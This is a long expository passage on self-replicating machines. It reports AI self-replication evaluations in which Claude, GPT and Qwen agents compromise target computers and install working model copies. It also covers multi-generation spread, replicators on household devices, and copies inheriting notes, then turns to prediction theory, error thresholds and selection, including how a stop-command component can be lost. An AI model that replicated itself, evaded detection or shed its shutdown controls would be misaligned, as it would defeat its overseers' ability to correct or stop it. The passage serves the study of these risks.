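The rise from 6% to 81% took nine months, measured by the models' release dates. However, the Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model, whose weights are public, instead of copying themselves. Their own weights are kept private by their developers. Only the Qwen models' results measure self-replication, and the best is 33%.

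The improvement also came almost entirely from installing a working copy, since all three Claude models gained control of the target in at least 97% of runs. Claude Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the weights, and Claude Opus 4.5 usually failed to get the installed model to respond.

The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 times out of 124, so it produced a working copy in 7% of all runs. Leaving out refusals is reasonable for measuring ability, but a forecast of how often models would spread unprompted would also need to account for how often they try. The AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although the success rate it measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

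### From one copy to a population

When Air and colleagues started new runs from successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B, 9% of runs produced a second generation and 6% a third. The targets differed between generations, so the decline does not necessarily mean the copies were worse. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

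A population can grow with a success rate of 6% because each copy can make repeated attempts. If each attempt takes an hour, a copy would succeed about once every 17 hours, and the population would grow if copies survived longer than that on average. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, which would be enough time for a copy to replicate about 14 times. This calculation assumes that there is always another suitable target and that failed attempts do not attract attention.

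The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Palisade's public simulator similarly assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and combines this with the measured success rates and copying times. In the simulation, Claude Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, so the number of copies doubles about every 53 minutes. At that pace there would be 169 million copies after a day and more than two trillion after a day and a half, far more than the number of computers in the world. Palisade describes the simulator's result as an upper limit.

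The missing number is how many computers an AI replicator could both take over and run on, the equivalent of V for Code Red. The models in Palisade's tests needed one or two data-centre graphics processors, and few servers reachable from the Internet have them. The experimenters also told each agent where to find its target. Air and colleagues think finding suitable computers would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

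### How realistic were the tests?

Security experts objected to Palisade's results. Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues acknowledge that each target had a single easy weakness and no further defences. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an attempt would work on a well-run network. The rise in those rates over nine months is better evidence, because all the Claude models faced the same kind of target.

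O'Reilly also argued that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every copy would be very noticeable. Air and colleagues reply that organisations that work with AI routinely move files of this size. This helps a replicator mainly at such organisations, which are also the most likely to have the processors it needs. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes another expert, Watkins, who considered replication currently infeasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos because of the resources it would need.

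Some agents have much less to copy. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that OpenClaw and similar agents consist of about 50 kilobytes of text files that direct a model. If the model runs on a company's servers, such an agent can spread without copying the model's weights. The company could then stop every copy of the agent by cutting off access to the model, as long as it could recognise the copies and they had no other model to switch to.

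A worm can also run a model on the computers it infects. In the newsletter *Import AI*, Clark describes a prototype, built by researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions, that uses infected computers' graphics processors to run the model that plans further infections. The owners of the infected computers would then pay for all of the worm's computing.

### Slow replicators on household devices

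Self-replicating models may not need data-centre processors. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic considered models that would spread among cheap devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They expect that small models could do this within months, with a doubling time of days. Digital Trends reported a doubling time of roughly a day, but the measurements suggest that it would be longer.

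Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that Anthropic's researchers connected 15 television boxes, costing about $55 each, and ran a single model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) across them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. From the measured speeds, the researchers estimated that this model would need 71 to 150 hours to set itself up on new devices, and that a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, would need 28 to 51 hours. Even the shortest of these times is about 12,000 times Slammer's average replication time.

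The slow model is more flexible than Slammer, which could infect only computers with one particular flaw. In the tests, Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware. If a replicator could adapt to many kinds of device, fixing one flaw would no longer remove most of its potential hosts. In the worm equation, s would be tiny but V might be very large. The tests do not show how large V would be, because setting up a model on a device is easier than gaining control of it.

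Another experiment tested spreading across a simplified network of eight simulated devices, with some security measures removed. GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was far too large to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each one. No other model with public weights completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. The experiment showed that a large model could organise the spread of a small one, but nobody had yet demonstrated a small model spreading by itself.

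Zhou and Freeman's forecast depends on small models matching GLM-5.2's ability. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the individual steps, but made mistakes when combining them. If such models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. That extrapolation uses a general measure of AI ability, which may not track reliability on long sequences of steps. An equally capable small model would still be slow on a television box.

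Copies could also learn from their predecessors. According to Digital Trends, when instances of Qwen3.5-9B read notes left by earlier instances, their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. If the whole replication process succeeded at these rates and every copy made one attempt per round, one copy would become about 1,700 after twenty rounds at 45%, and about 198,000 at 84%. A forecast based on the first generation's success rate would then be more than a hundred times too low. Later copies would also inherit the notes, and could come to behave differently from the seed as a result.

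Critics doubted that a replicator of this kind would achieve much. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems. Criminals have long built ordinary botnets, networks of devices they control, from the same kinds of equipment. The Kimwolf botnet had more than two million devices at its peak. Anthropic estimates that a network of that size could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, with the combined output of only about 40 older data-centre processors. Tom's Hardware adds that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take a single agent about 6,300 years.

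The spread could take far less than 6,300 years, because a growing population would share the work. If every infected device immediately started on another and each took 28 hours, one device would become two million after 21 doublings, or less than 25 days. The low computing power is a better reason for doubt, as is the heavy network traffic that Tom's Hardware expects the copies to produce.

Losses could also prevent growth. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the network would keep growing only if infected devices infected enough others. Suppose that a model needs all 15 of its television boxes, and that each box has a 1% chance per day of dropping out because its owner unplugs or resets it. If copying takes 71 hours, a group of boxes has a 64% chance of staying intact until copying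 finishes. The number of groups then grows by 28% every 71 hours and doubles in about eight days. If copying takes 150 hours, the chance falls to 39% and the population shrinks. A replicator that could replace a missing box without starting again could keep growing despite more losses.

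## Can a population's behaviour be worked out from the rules its members follow?

The forecasts for worms and television boxes relied on measured rates. The designer of a replicator would have something better, the complete rules that every copy follows. But the theory of computation shows that sometimes nobody can calculate from the rules what a billion copies will do, however long they spend on it, even when the rules are simple and nothing happens by chance.

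### Questions with no general method of solution

The clearest examples are cellular automata, grids of cells that all update by the same fixed rule. In the Game of Life, a cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on if two or three of them are. No method can correctly predict, for every pattern drawn on an endless grid, whether it will ever die out.

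The reason is the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually finish. If such a checker, H, existed, a programmer could use it to write a program, D. D takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. If the result is "finishes", D runs forever, and if the result is "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, H's result is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

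The proof carries over to patterns in the Game of Life because people can build working computers inside it. They can design one that runs any chosen program and destroys itself if the program finishes. A method for telling whether any pattern dies out would therefore solve the halting problem. *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985) extends the conclusion to whether a starting pattern grows without limit or replicates itself. These questions are undecidable, meaning that no single method answers them for every pattern.

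This result requires an endless grid. A finite grid has a finite number of states, so it must eventually return to an earlier one and repeat itself, as Norton's ring of programs does. Running it for long enough always settles the question, but 100 on-off cells have about 10<sup>30</sup> possible states, and going through them all at a trillion steps a second would take 40 billion years. For automata that can act as general-purpose computers, Wolfram places the finite-grid version of this question in a class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast general solution.

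### Outcomes that only a run can reveal

A question about a fixed time, such as what the grid will look like after a million steps, can always be answered by going through every step, but there may be no faster way to answer it.

The 256 simplest automata, called elementary automata, show the difference. Each is a single row of on-off cells in which a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. In rule 128, a cell stays on only if it and both neighbours are on. A solid block of 2,001 lit cells therefore loses one cell at each end every step, and we can calculate that 201 remain after 900 steps without running the automaton. Rule 110, by contrast, can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row. A general shortcut for rule 110 would therefore be a shortcut for every computation, including those of the computer using the shortcut. Wolfram concludes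 that the only general way to find the detailed future of such a system is to follow it step by step, and calls this property computational irreducibility.

He also suggested that irreducibility is common in nature, but this is hard to establish because failing to find a shortcut does not prove that none exists. When Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, rule 110 was the only elementary automaton they knew of that had been proved irreducible.

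*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) builds a definition of emergence on the same idea. A large-scale property is weakly emergent if the rules for the parts and the outside conditions determine it, but it can be derived only by simulation. This is narrower than Stepney and colleagues' test, which counts a glider as emergent because describing it takes concepts that the rules lack. A glider's long-term path is not weakly emergent, because it can be worked out without a simulation. The glider repeats its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, so after four million steps it will have moved a million cells.

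Bedau's example is the R pentomino, a five-cell pattern in the Game of Life that expands irregularly and throws off gliders. The only known way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it. The growth ends at step 1,103, leaving 116 lit cells that form stationary objects, blinking objects and six gliders that move away. Its future from then on is easy to predict. A short run was therefore enough to determine that this pattern doesn't grow forever, though no method can determine that for every pattern.

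*Strengthening Weak Emergence* attributes to Wilson, among others, the objection that "only by simulation" describes what people know and not the system itself. Bedau maintains that even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps. That is true if no shortcut exists, but the absence of a shortcut is only an assumption for the R pentomino.

### What the limits rule out

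Undecidability means that no single method can correctly answer questions about the unlimited future of every possible design. An engineer may still be able to answer them for a particular design, or can choose a design that is easy to analyse. Norton, for example, proved exactly what his replicating programs would do.

Irreducibility rules out a shortcut to the full details of a particular system, but not a simulation that runs faster than the system. If the van-sized machines double daily, growing from one to a billion takes about a month and adds up to about a billion machine-days. If each machine makes one simple decision a second, a computer that could process a trillion decisions a second would simulate that month in about a minute and a half. Simulating real machines would take far more calculation per decision, because the computer would also have to simulate the ground, the weather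 and the wear on the machines' parts. Bedau treats such outside influences as inputs to the simulation, so anyone making a forecast would have to guess them.

Neither limit rules out predicting a system's behaviour in less than full detail. Wolfram acknowledges that people may still find questions about an irreducible system that take less computation to answer.

### When averages become steady

The simplest of these questions concern averages, which become steadier as the number of independent machines grows, as in the earlier example of idle machines. Suppose each machine has a 10% chance of breaking down on any given day. The standard deviation for a single machine is σ = √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, and for the average of N machines it is

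σ/√N

Among a million machines, the share that breaks down each day typically differs from 10% by 0.03 percentage points, so the number of breakdowns will be between 99,400 and 100,600 on 19 days out of 20.

If machines tend to fail together, a larger population helps much less. Let ρ be the correlation between any two machines, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The standard deviation of the average is then

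σ√(1/N + ρ(1 − 1/N))

If each machine's behaviour has standard deviation σ and every pair of machines has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their average approaches σ√ρ, not zero, as the population grows. With a correlation of only 0.01, the average of a billion machines is no more predictable than the average of 100 independent ones.

A rare shared fault can produce such a correlation. Suppose an error in the common program stops every machine on one day in a thousand. The standard deviation for a million machines then rises from 0.03 to 2.8 percentage points. The population is as steady as before on the other 999 days, so a long record of ordinary days would not reveal the danger.

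Inheritance also makes machines alike. Two founders might start at two equally good ore pits, one at each. The machines copy themselves at random moments, and each new machine works at its parent's pit. The third machine is equally likely to join either pit. If it joins pit A, the fourth has a two-thirds chance of joining A as well. With four machines, the chances of having one, two or three at pit A are therefore all one-third. Every split remains equally likely as the population grows, even to a billion machines. With 1,000 founders, 500 at each pit, the final share at A typically differs from half by only 1.6 percentage points. The average of an inherited trait like this is predictable only if there are many founders, however many descendants there are.

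### Replacing individuals with an equation

Averages are harder to calculate when members affect one another. A mean-field model simplifies the calculation by ignoring who interacts with whom and assuming that each member meets a typical sample of the population. Researchers in swarm robotics, which studies large groups of simple robots, use such models to work out how a group will behave from the program of a single robot.

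Suppose N robots drive around a yard, and a robot that meets another stops for an average of one minute before moving on. With 100 robots in the yard, a moving robot meets another twice a minute, and the rate is proportional to N. If M is the number of robots moving, then

dM/dt = (N − M) − 0.02NM

where time is in minutes. The first term counts robots that start moving again and the second counts those that stop. When the two balance,

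M = N/(1 + 0.02N)

With 100 robots, 33 are moving at any time. That number rises to 40 with 200 robots and 48 with 1,000, but never exceeds 50. This limit isn't written into any robot's program, but it follows from the equation without a simulation. The model would overestimate how many robots are moving if stopped robots blocked a narrow gap and others piled up behind them, because it leaves out where the robots are.

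The equation for the Code Red worm was also a mean-field model, since it treated every copy as equally likely to find any vulnerable computer. It matched the actual number of copies reasonably well because the worm did search at random.

Crutchfield and Görnerup, in *Objects That Make Objects*, tested a mean-field equation on a population whose members build one another. Their machines are abstract devices that read a string of 0s and 1s and write another string. In each round, the computer picks two machines at random and joins them, so that one reads what the other writes. The combined machine then replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. The equation for the share f<sub>k</sub> of type k in the next round is

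f<sub>k</sub> = (sum of f<sub>i</sub> f<sub>j</sub> over all pairs i, j that produce k) / (the same sum for all types)

One simulation started with 100,000 machines, drawn evenly from the 15 simplest types. After a million replications, only nine types remained, and they formed a stable network in which they produced one another. Crutchfield and Görnerup report that the equation predicted "quite well" how each type's share of the population changed.

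One can even work out by hand which nine types survive. Each of the 15 types allows some combination of four conversions: 0 to 0, 0 to 1, 1 to 0 and 1 to 1. In the nine surviving types, what the machine writes does not depend on which acceptable symbol it reads. Such a machine accepts 0, 1 or both, and writes 0, 1 or either, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 types. Joining one of these to any other machine produces another of the nine, or a machine that does nothing, because the join cannot restore the missing link between input and output. The other six types, including the one that copies its input exactly, can come only from two parents among the six. These types start with 40% of the population, so only 16% of pairings have two such parents, and that figure falls with their share until they eventually disappear.

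This case suited a mean-field model because the machines mixed perfectly and there were only 225 ordered pairings to work out. For populations of more complicated machines, Crutchfield and Görnerup instead reported averages from 50 simulation runs. Machines on a plain would also interact mostly with their neighbours rather than mixing perfectly.

### Predicting a blurred picture

Coarse-graining is another way to leave out details. It replaces blocks of neighbouring cells with single larger cells and looks for a rule that those larger cells follow. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, required the coarse rule to be exactly right for every starting row. If f is one step of the original rule, g is one step of the coarse rule and P is the blurring of blocks of N cells, then every starting row a must satisfy

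P(f<sup>Nt</sup>(a)) = g<sup>t</sup>(P(a))

Running the original rule for N × t steps and then blurring gives the same result as blurring first and then running the coarse rule for t steps.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found at least one coarse version of 240 of the 256 elementary automata. The remaining 16 may only need larger blocks than their computers could search. One of the 240 is rule 146, in which a cell will be on at the next step if it and both neighbours are on, or if it is off and exactly one neighbour is on. Its pattern looks random. The researchers grouped the cells in threes and counted a group as on only if all three cells were on. The groups then follow rule 128, under which solid rows shrink from both ends. A solid row of 15 groups will disappear after eight coarse steps, or 24 original ones, whatever the scattered cells around it do. A group that is off stays off at every later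 coarse step.

A coarse traffic model comes closer to describing what an engineer might want to know about a billion machines. In rule 184, a car moves forward whenever the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the road into pairs of cells and recorded only whether each pair held no cars, one or two. These counts follow an exact rule of their own, and they show empty road, flowing traffic and jams, but not individual cars.

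These results do not show that irreducible systems are usually predictable in useful ways. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is, but its simple coarse version predicts only that a certain five-cell pattern, 01010, never appears after the start. To show that a more useful prediction is possible in principle, Israeli and Goldenfeld combined rules 110 and 128 in one automaton, giving each cell a separate symbol for each rule. The whole system is irreducible, but anyone can predict the rule 128 symbols by ignoring the rule 110 symbols. The example is artificial, since the two rules never affect each other.

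Blurring also requires someone to decide which details matter. Weeks (2010), in *Neutral Emergence and Coarse Graining Cellular Automata*, found that the same automaton can have several coarse versions, none of which is uniquely correct and all of which lose information. A description that tracks traffic jams accurately may be useless for finding one machine that does not respond to a stop command.

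### What simulated replicators did

When neither an equation nor a coarse rule is available, people can run a simulation many times and look for regularities. Schmickl and Stefanec (2015) did this in *Population Dynamics of Self-Replicating Cell-like Structures Emerging from Chaos*, with 8,000 identical particles scattered at random over a square. Each particle follows a movement rule that contains no instruction for copying: at each step, it turns by 180 degrees, turns a further 17 degrees towards the more crowded side for every neighbour within a fixed distance, and then moves forward.

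In all nine runs, a dense cluster formed, grew into a larger ring-like "cell" and replicated. Schmickl and Stefanec modelled the population as a whole by fitting a logistic curve to the number of cells in one run. The curve has a growth rate of 0.00071 per step, which means a doubling time of about 980 steps, and a ceiling of about 51 cells. They also recorded how often particles moved between five levels of crowding. Those rates could be used in a model that treats each particle's moves between levels as random.

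Both models take their numbers from the simulation, so neither predicts the cells from the movement rule. Counting the raw material would have given too high a ceiling. A cell contains about 48 particles, so 8,000 particles are enough for 167 cells, more than three times the number that formed. At the ceiling, about two-thirds of the particles were still loose, but they were spread too thinly to make more cells. An engineer who estimated the final number of machines from a survey of the ore could also overestimate it, if machines stopped copying once the remaining ore was too scattered. The nine earlier runs would be a better guide to a tenth run, because their populations all levelled off at similar sizes.

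Members that learn might seem harder to describe with a simple equation. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated predators that learned by trial and error how to hunt. The runs started with 10,000 predators and 5,000 prey. Predators had to form groups to catch prey, and starved if they failed. Both populations rose and fell in cycles resembling those of the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard mean-field model in ecology:

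dp/dt = αp − βpq

dq/dt = δpq − γq

p is the number of prey and q is the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate α and predators die at rate γ. The terms containing pq represent successful hunts.

Yang and colleagues fitted the equations after running the simulation. The fitted values of α, 0.0067 and 0.0086, were fairly close to the programmed birth rates of 0.006 and 0.01. The fitted death rate is less convincing. In the first case it was 0.001, which implies that predators without prey would survive for 1,000 steps on average, but a predator that started with normal health and caught nothing would starve after 100. Stored food may explain some of the gap. The equations therefore describe the shape of the cycles better than what happens to each predator.

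The cycles also depended on continued learning. When Yang and colleagues switched off learning in trained predators and moved them to a world where prey bred faster, the prey filled the map, and the predators could no longer form hunting groups and all starved. With learning on, the cycles returned after a period of adjustment. All the predators shared one neural network, so a change to it affected them all at once.

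Their largest simulation, with two million predators, tested a different kind of behaviour. The experimenters kept the number of predators fixed and alternated between supplying prey that only a group could catch and prey that a predator could catch alone. The share of predators in groups fell almost to zero when the easy prey arrived and rose sharply when the difficult prey did. The experimenters could have predicted the direction of these changes from the predators' incentives, without knowing what any individual would do.

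In *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, Jain, Reimers and Nichele (2026) show how a replicator's settings can combine unexpectedly. Each of 40,000 cells in a grid can hold a tiny neural network that determines whether the cell stays alive. Networks spread when a cell takes a slightly altered copy of a living neighbour's network. The researchers ran each of 24 combinations of settings five times, for up to 1,000 generations.

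The populations survived in 20 of the 24 combinations. Limiting each cell's lifespan to four or eight generations generally kept the grid sparse and varied, as old cells died and new ones replaced them. Without a limit, the grid filled up and settled into stable colonies. In the other four combinations, the populations died out within a few tens of generations. All four had a lifespan of four generations and a 50% chance per generation that a cell would replace its network with a neighbour's. Populations survived if cells either replaced their networks less often or lived for eight generations.

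Jain and colleagues explain the failures by saying that a working network was often overwritten before it had time to spread. That explanation makes sense, but they offered it after seeing the results. Someone who tested a short lifespan and frequent replacement separately would have concluded that both were safe. Two runs with identical settings also produced nearly the same visible colonies from different family lines, so similar populations can have different histories.

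### When the rules or their timing are unknown

People who encounter a population of replicators that somebody else built may have to infer its rules from its behaviour. Polhill, Hare and colleagues (2021), in *Using Agent-Based Models for Prediction in Complex and Wicked Systems*, argue that complexity alone does not make this impossible. They ran the cellular automaton rule 110, treated the rule as unknown, and compared two successive snapshots with the output of all 256 elementary rules. Although rule 110 is irreducible, most trials left only one possible rule when the second snapshot contained about 20 cells, and simulating that rule gave an exact forecast.

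The search becomes impractical for larger sets of rules. Allowing three states per cell instead of two raises the number of possible rules from 256 to 7.6 trillion, and the family that contains the Game of Life has about 10<sup>154</sup>. Timing adds another problem, because real machines do not all act at the same moment. If ten cells update one after another in an unknown order, there are (10!)<sup>10</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>65</sup>, possible sequences over ten rounds. Nobody could check them all, even knowing the rule. But the sequence may not matter for a less detailed forecast. Schmickl and Stefanec's particles moved in random order, and self-replicating cells appeared every time.

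Path-dependence, in which early events affect what can happen later, looks like a more serious obstacle. In the example with two ore pits, the first few copies largely decide how a billion machines will be divided, and nobody can know the split in advance. But Polhill and colleagues point out that path-dependence also makes some futures impossible, and ruling out a disastrous one can be useful even if many others remain. Path-dependence can also improve forecasts over time. Someone who waited until the two pits held 1,000 machines could predict the final split with a typical error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

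Polhill and colleagues consider novelty a much greater obstacle than either complexity or path-dependence. If a population starts to enter states that nobody has observed it in before, many different rules would fit all the past observations equally well but give completely different predictions, so even unlimited computing power could not determine which rules are right. A designer who has the full rules avoids this problem as long as every copy keeps them, but not if the copies mutate or rewrite their own programs.

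## Would the copies change, and could anyone foresee how?

If every copy followed the seed's instructions exactly, a designer would have only one set of rules to analyse. But copies might come to differ from the seed through copying errors, learning or rewriting their own programs. Competition between versions would then affect which became common.

### How many copying errors can a population tolerate?

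Copying fidelity is the probability that a copy carries the same instructions as its parent. Suppose the description has L symbols and the copier gets each one wrong with probability u. The fidelity is then

(1 − u)<sup>L</sup> ≈ e<sup>−uL</sup>

If a machine's description is a billion bits long and copying makes one error per billion bits on average, the probability of an error-free copy is e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 37%, so most copies would differ from their parents in at least one bit.

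In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much error a population can tolerate before it loses its original instructions. Suppose machines with the original description make s times as many copies as altered machines do on average. Only a fraction e<sup>−uL</sup> of the originals' copies are intact, so the originals can hold their place only if s × e<sup>−uL</sup> is greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives the error threshold:

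u < ln(s)/L

If the originals copy twice as fast as altered machines, ln(s) is 0.69, so a billion-bit description survives only if the copier makes fewer than 0.69 errors per billion bits. The limit rises only to 2.3 errors if the originals copy ten times as fast, and falls to about 0.1 if they copy 10% faster. A description ten times as long needs a copier ten times as accurate. The formula assumes that every bit affects the machine. If only 1% did, the limit would be 100 times higher.

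A population that crosses the threshold does not have to shrink, because altered machines that still work can keep multiplying while the original design disappears.

A component that makes a machine obey a stop command is especially vulnerable because it does not help the machine copy itself. Machines that have lost it copy at least as fast as those that still have it, so for this component s is at most 1 and ln(s) is at most zero. Competition will therefore not preserve it, however accurate the copier is. The loss could still be slow. If the component takes up 1,000 bits, the copier makes one error per ten billion bits, and losing the component brings no advantage, about 10% of machines would have a damaged one after a million generations.

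### Error-checking and its limits

Error checking can make accidental changes far rarer. The copier can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole description, and the new machine can recalculate it before starting work. With a well-designed 256-bit checksum, a damaged description has about a 1 in 10<sup>77</sup> chance of passing. At one error per billion bits, 63% of billion-bit copies fail the check, so a machine needs 2.7 attempts on average to make a good one.

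Another method is to store three copies of the description and follow the majority at each bit. A bit is then wrong only if two copies have an error there, which has a probability of about 3u<sup>2</sup>. A billion-bit description would pick up an error about once in 330 million copyings.

*Why Is There No von Neumann Probe on Ceres?* (Axel Kowald, 2015) used accumulating errors to explain why nobody has found alien probes in the Solar System. A probe with slightly inaccurate tools builds one with less accurate tools, which then builds an even worse one. Kowald concluded that if resources and lifespans are limited, the best design for a probe always ends in breakdown. Each civilisation would then have only a small sphere of probes around it.

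Error correction answers the part of this argument about the description. Crossing the Galaxy in steps of 10 light-years takes 10,000 copyings, and with the three-copy method the chance of any error along the way is about 1 in 33,000. Worn tools are a harder problem, because a machine cannot detect faults too small for its instruments to measure. But a probe could calibrate its instruments against something that does not wear out, such as the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, and reject inaccurate parts. Inaccuracies would then not build up from one generation to the next. Kowald's explanation, like Sagan and Newman's, would also fail if a single civilisation put accuracy ahead of speed.

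These checks show only that a copy matches its parent. They do not stop a parent from changing its own program before it copies itself, or from leaving notes for its successors, as Qwen3.5-9B did in Anthropic's tests.

### How a variant takes over

Selection is the spread of variants that leave more copies, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose machines of type i have a net growth rate f<sub>i</sub> and make up a share x<sub>i</sub> of the population. Their share changes at the rate

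dx<sub>i</sub>/dt = x<sub>i</sub>(f<sub>i</sub> − f̄)

where f̄ is the average growth rate of the whole population, x<sub>1</sub>f<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>f<sub>2</sub> + … . This is the replicator equation. A type's share rises if it grows faster than average and falls if it grows more slowly, even if the whole population is shrinking.

Suppose a variant makes 10% more copies per generation than the original machines do. The ratio of variants to originals then grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. If the variant starts as one machine in a million, the two types become equally common after n generations, where 1.1<sup>n</sup> is a million:

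n = ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.1) ≈ 145

The variant makes up less than 1% of the population for the first 97 generations, so an engineer who inspected a hundred machines at random would usually miss it. It then rises from 1% to 99% in another 96 generations.

This is slow compared with growth from a seed. A population that doubles every generation grows from one machine to a billion in thirty generations, and in that time the variant's share rises only from one in a million to one in 57,000. A modest advantage matters more after the population reaches its ceiling, when new machines only replace lost ones.

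Most new variants would also disappear by chance. When the population is at its ceiling, an ordinary machine makes one copy on average before it breaks. A single variant that makes 1.1 copies has a 91% chance of eventually leaving no descendants, according to the formula for the extinction of a small seed. Even an engineer who knew exactly which changes were advantageous might therefore be unable to predict which would spread first.

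### Contests without a lasting winner

Selection is harder to forecast when a type's growth rate depends on how common the other types are. Suppose miners dig ore, thieves steal parts from miners, and guards carry armour that defeats thieves but slows their own copying. Thieves then outgrow miners, guards outgrow thieves, and miners outgrow guards. Let the miners' growth rate per generation be

0.1 × (share of guards − share of thieves)

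with matching formulas for the other two types. The shares then go round in a cycle forever. When the three types are nearly equal in number, each cycle takes about 109 generations. If the engineer's estimate of the 0.1 is 10% too high, the forecast will be a whole cycle ahead after about ten cycles.

Small changes to the formulas also alter the long-term outcome. If a winning type gains slightly more than a losing type loses, the shares settle at one-third each. If it gains slightly less, the swings widen until each type in turn comes close to extinction.

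Contests of this kind can also become chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences grow until long-range forecasts are useless. A single population of three types cannot become chaotic under the continuous-time replicator equation, because two numbers fully describe its state. But *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two-Person Game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) found chaos in a pair of linked replicator equations that described two players learning to play rock–paper–scissors against each other.

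### Learning and redesign

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares how fast a population adapts to a changed environment through selection, inherited learning and deliberate search. At the start, a few members behave in the best way for the new conditions and the rest behave in the old way. With selection alone, both behaviours stay fixed and only their shares change. If one in a million members starts with the better behaviour, and it has the 10% advantage from the earlier example, selection takes about 193 generations to close 99% of the gap between the population's average behaviour and the best one. If no member starts with the better behaviour, selection never closes the gap, because the model leaves out mutation.

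With inherited learning, the badly adapted machines close a fixed fraction of the remaining gap in each generation and pass on the improvement. If that fraction is 10%, they close 99% of the gap in 44 generations, even if no machine behaved well at the start. In the long run, learning that closes less than about 9% of the gap per generation would be worse than none, because partly improved machines would face weaker competition from the best ones and survive longer instead of disappearing.

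With deliberate search, each machine also tries several changes to itself and keeps the best. Suppose it tries ten changes per generation, and each closes a random fraction of the gap, from none to all of it. The population then typically closes 99% of the gap in two generations. This is the most favourable version of the model, because every attempt goes in the right direction and an outside evaluator always identifies the best one. If the problem is so hard that no attempt can close more than half the gap, reaching 99% takes about six generations, even with unlimited attempts in each. Real systems may also run out of improvements. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that most attempts at autonomous self-improvement soon level off.

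Search makes change faster, but not necessarily less predictable. Lo and Zhao find that if the evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour, machines that try more changes approach that behaviour more quickly, while their measured performance keeps improving. An observer could foresee where the machines were heading by knowing exactly what the evaluator rewarded, but not by knowing only what the designer wanted. Selection based on real outcomes might eventually correct the mistake, but this could be slow.

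### A trait that nobody selected

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on AI agents that had no information about it. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to the model. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem and earned 100 units of currency for submitting any answer. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was Claude's rewrite of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

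In one market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer, and average accuracy over ten runs rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but agents paid one unit for every token they wrote. Average token use fell from 309 to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The model needs to write out its working to solve such problems, so selection for short answers also favoured wrong ones. The surviving prompts included instructions to stay silent and show no steps.

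In the second market, the average agent at the start lost 209 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in five rounds. At the end, the average agent was still losing 60 units a round. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

A third set of runs had no market, and the experimenters replaced two agents at random each round. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, although with only ten runs this could have been chance. Another possible explanation is that Claude tends to make prompts more thorough when it rewrites them. Random bit errors have no such tendency, so a forecast for replicators that redesign themselves would also have to consider what kinds of change they tend to make.

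Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because researchers already knew that accuracy and length go together. The fall in accuracy was therefore foreseeable, but only to someone who knew about that connection. In a new kind of machine, engineers might not know which traits were connected until selection had changed them.

### Would the same population evolve the same way twice?

If repeated runs of a population end the same way, a trial run is a good guide to the real one. Taylor and Hallam tested this in *Replaying the Tape* with Cosmos, a system in which small self-copying programs live on a grid. The programs must collect energy to keep running, and random errors alter their code. Taylor and Hallam ran the system 19 times with the same 64 founders and the same settings, changing only the number that started the random-number generator.

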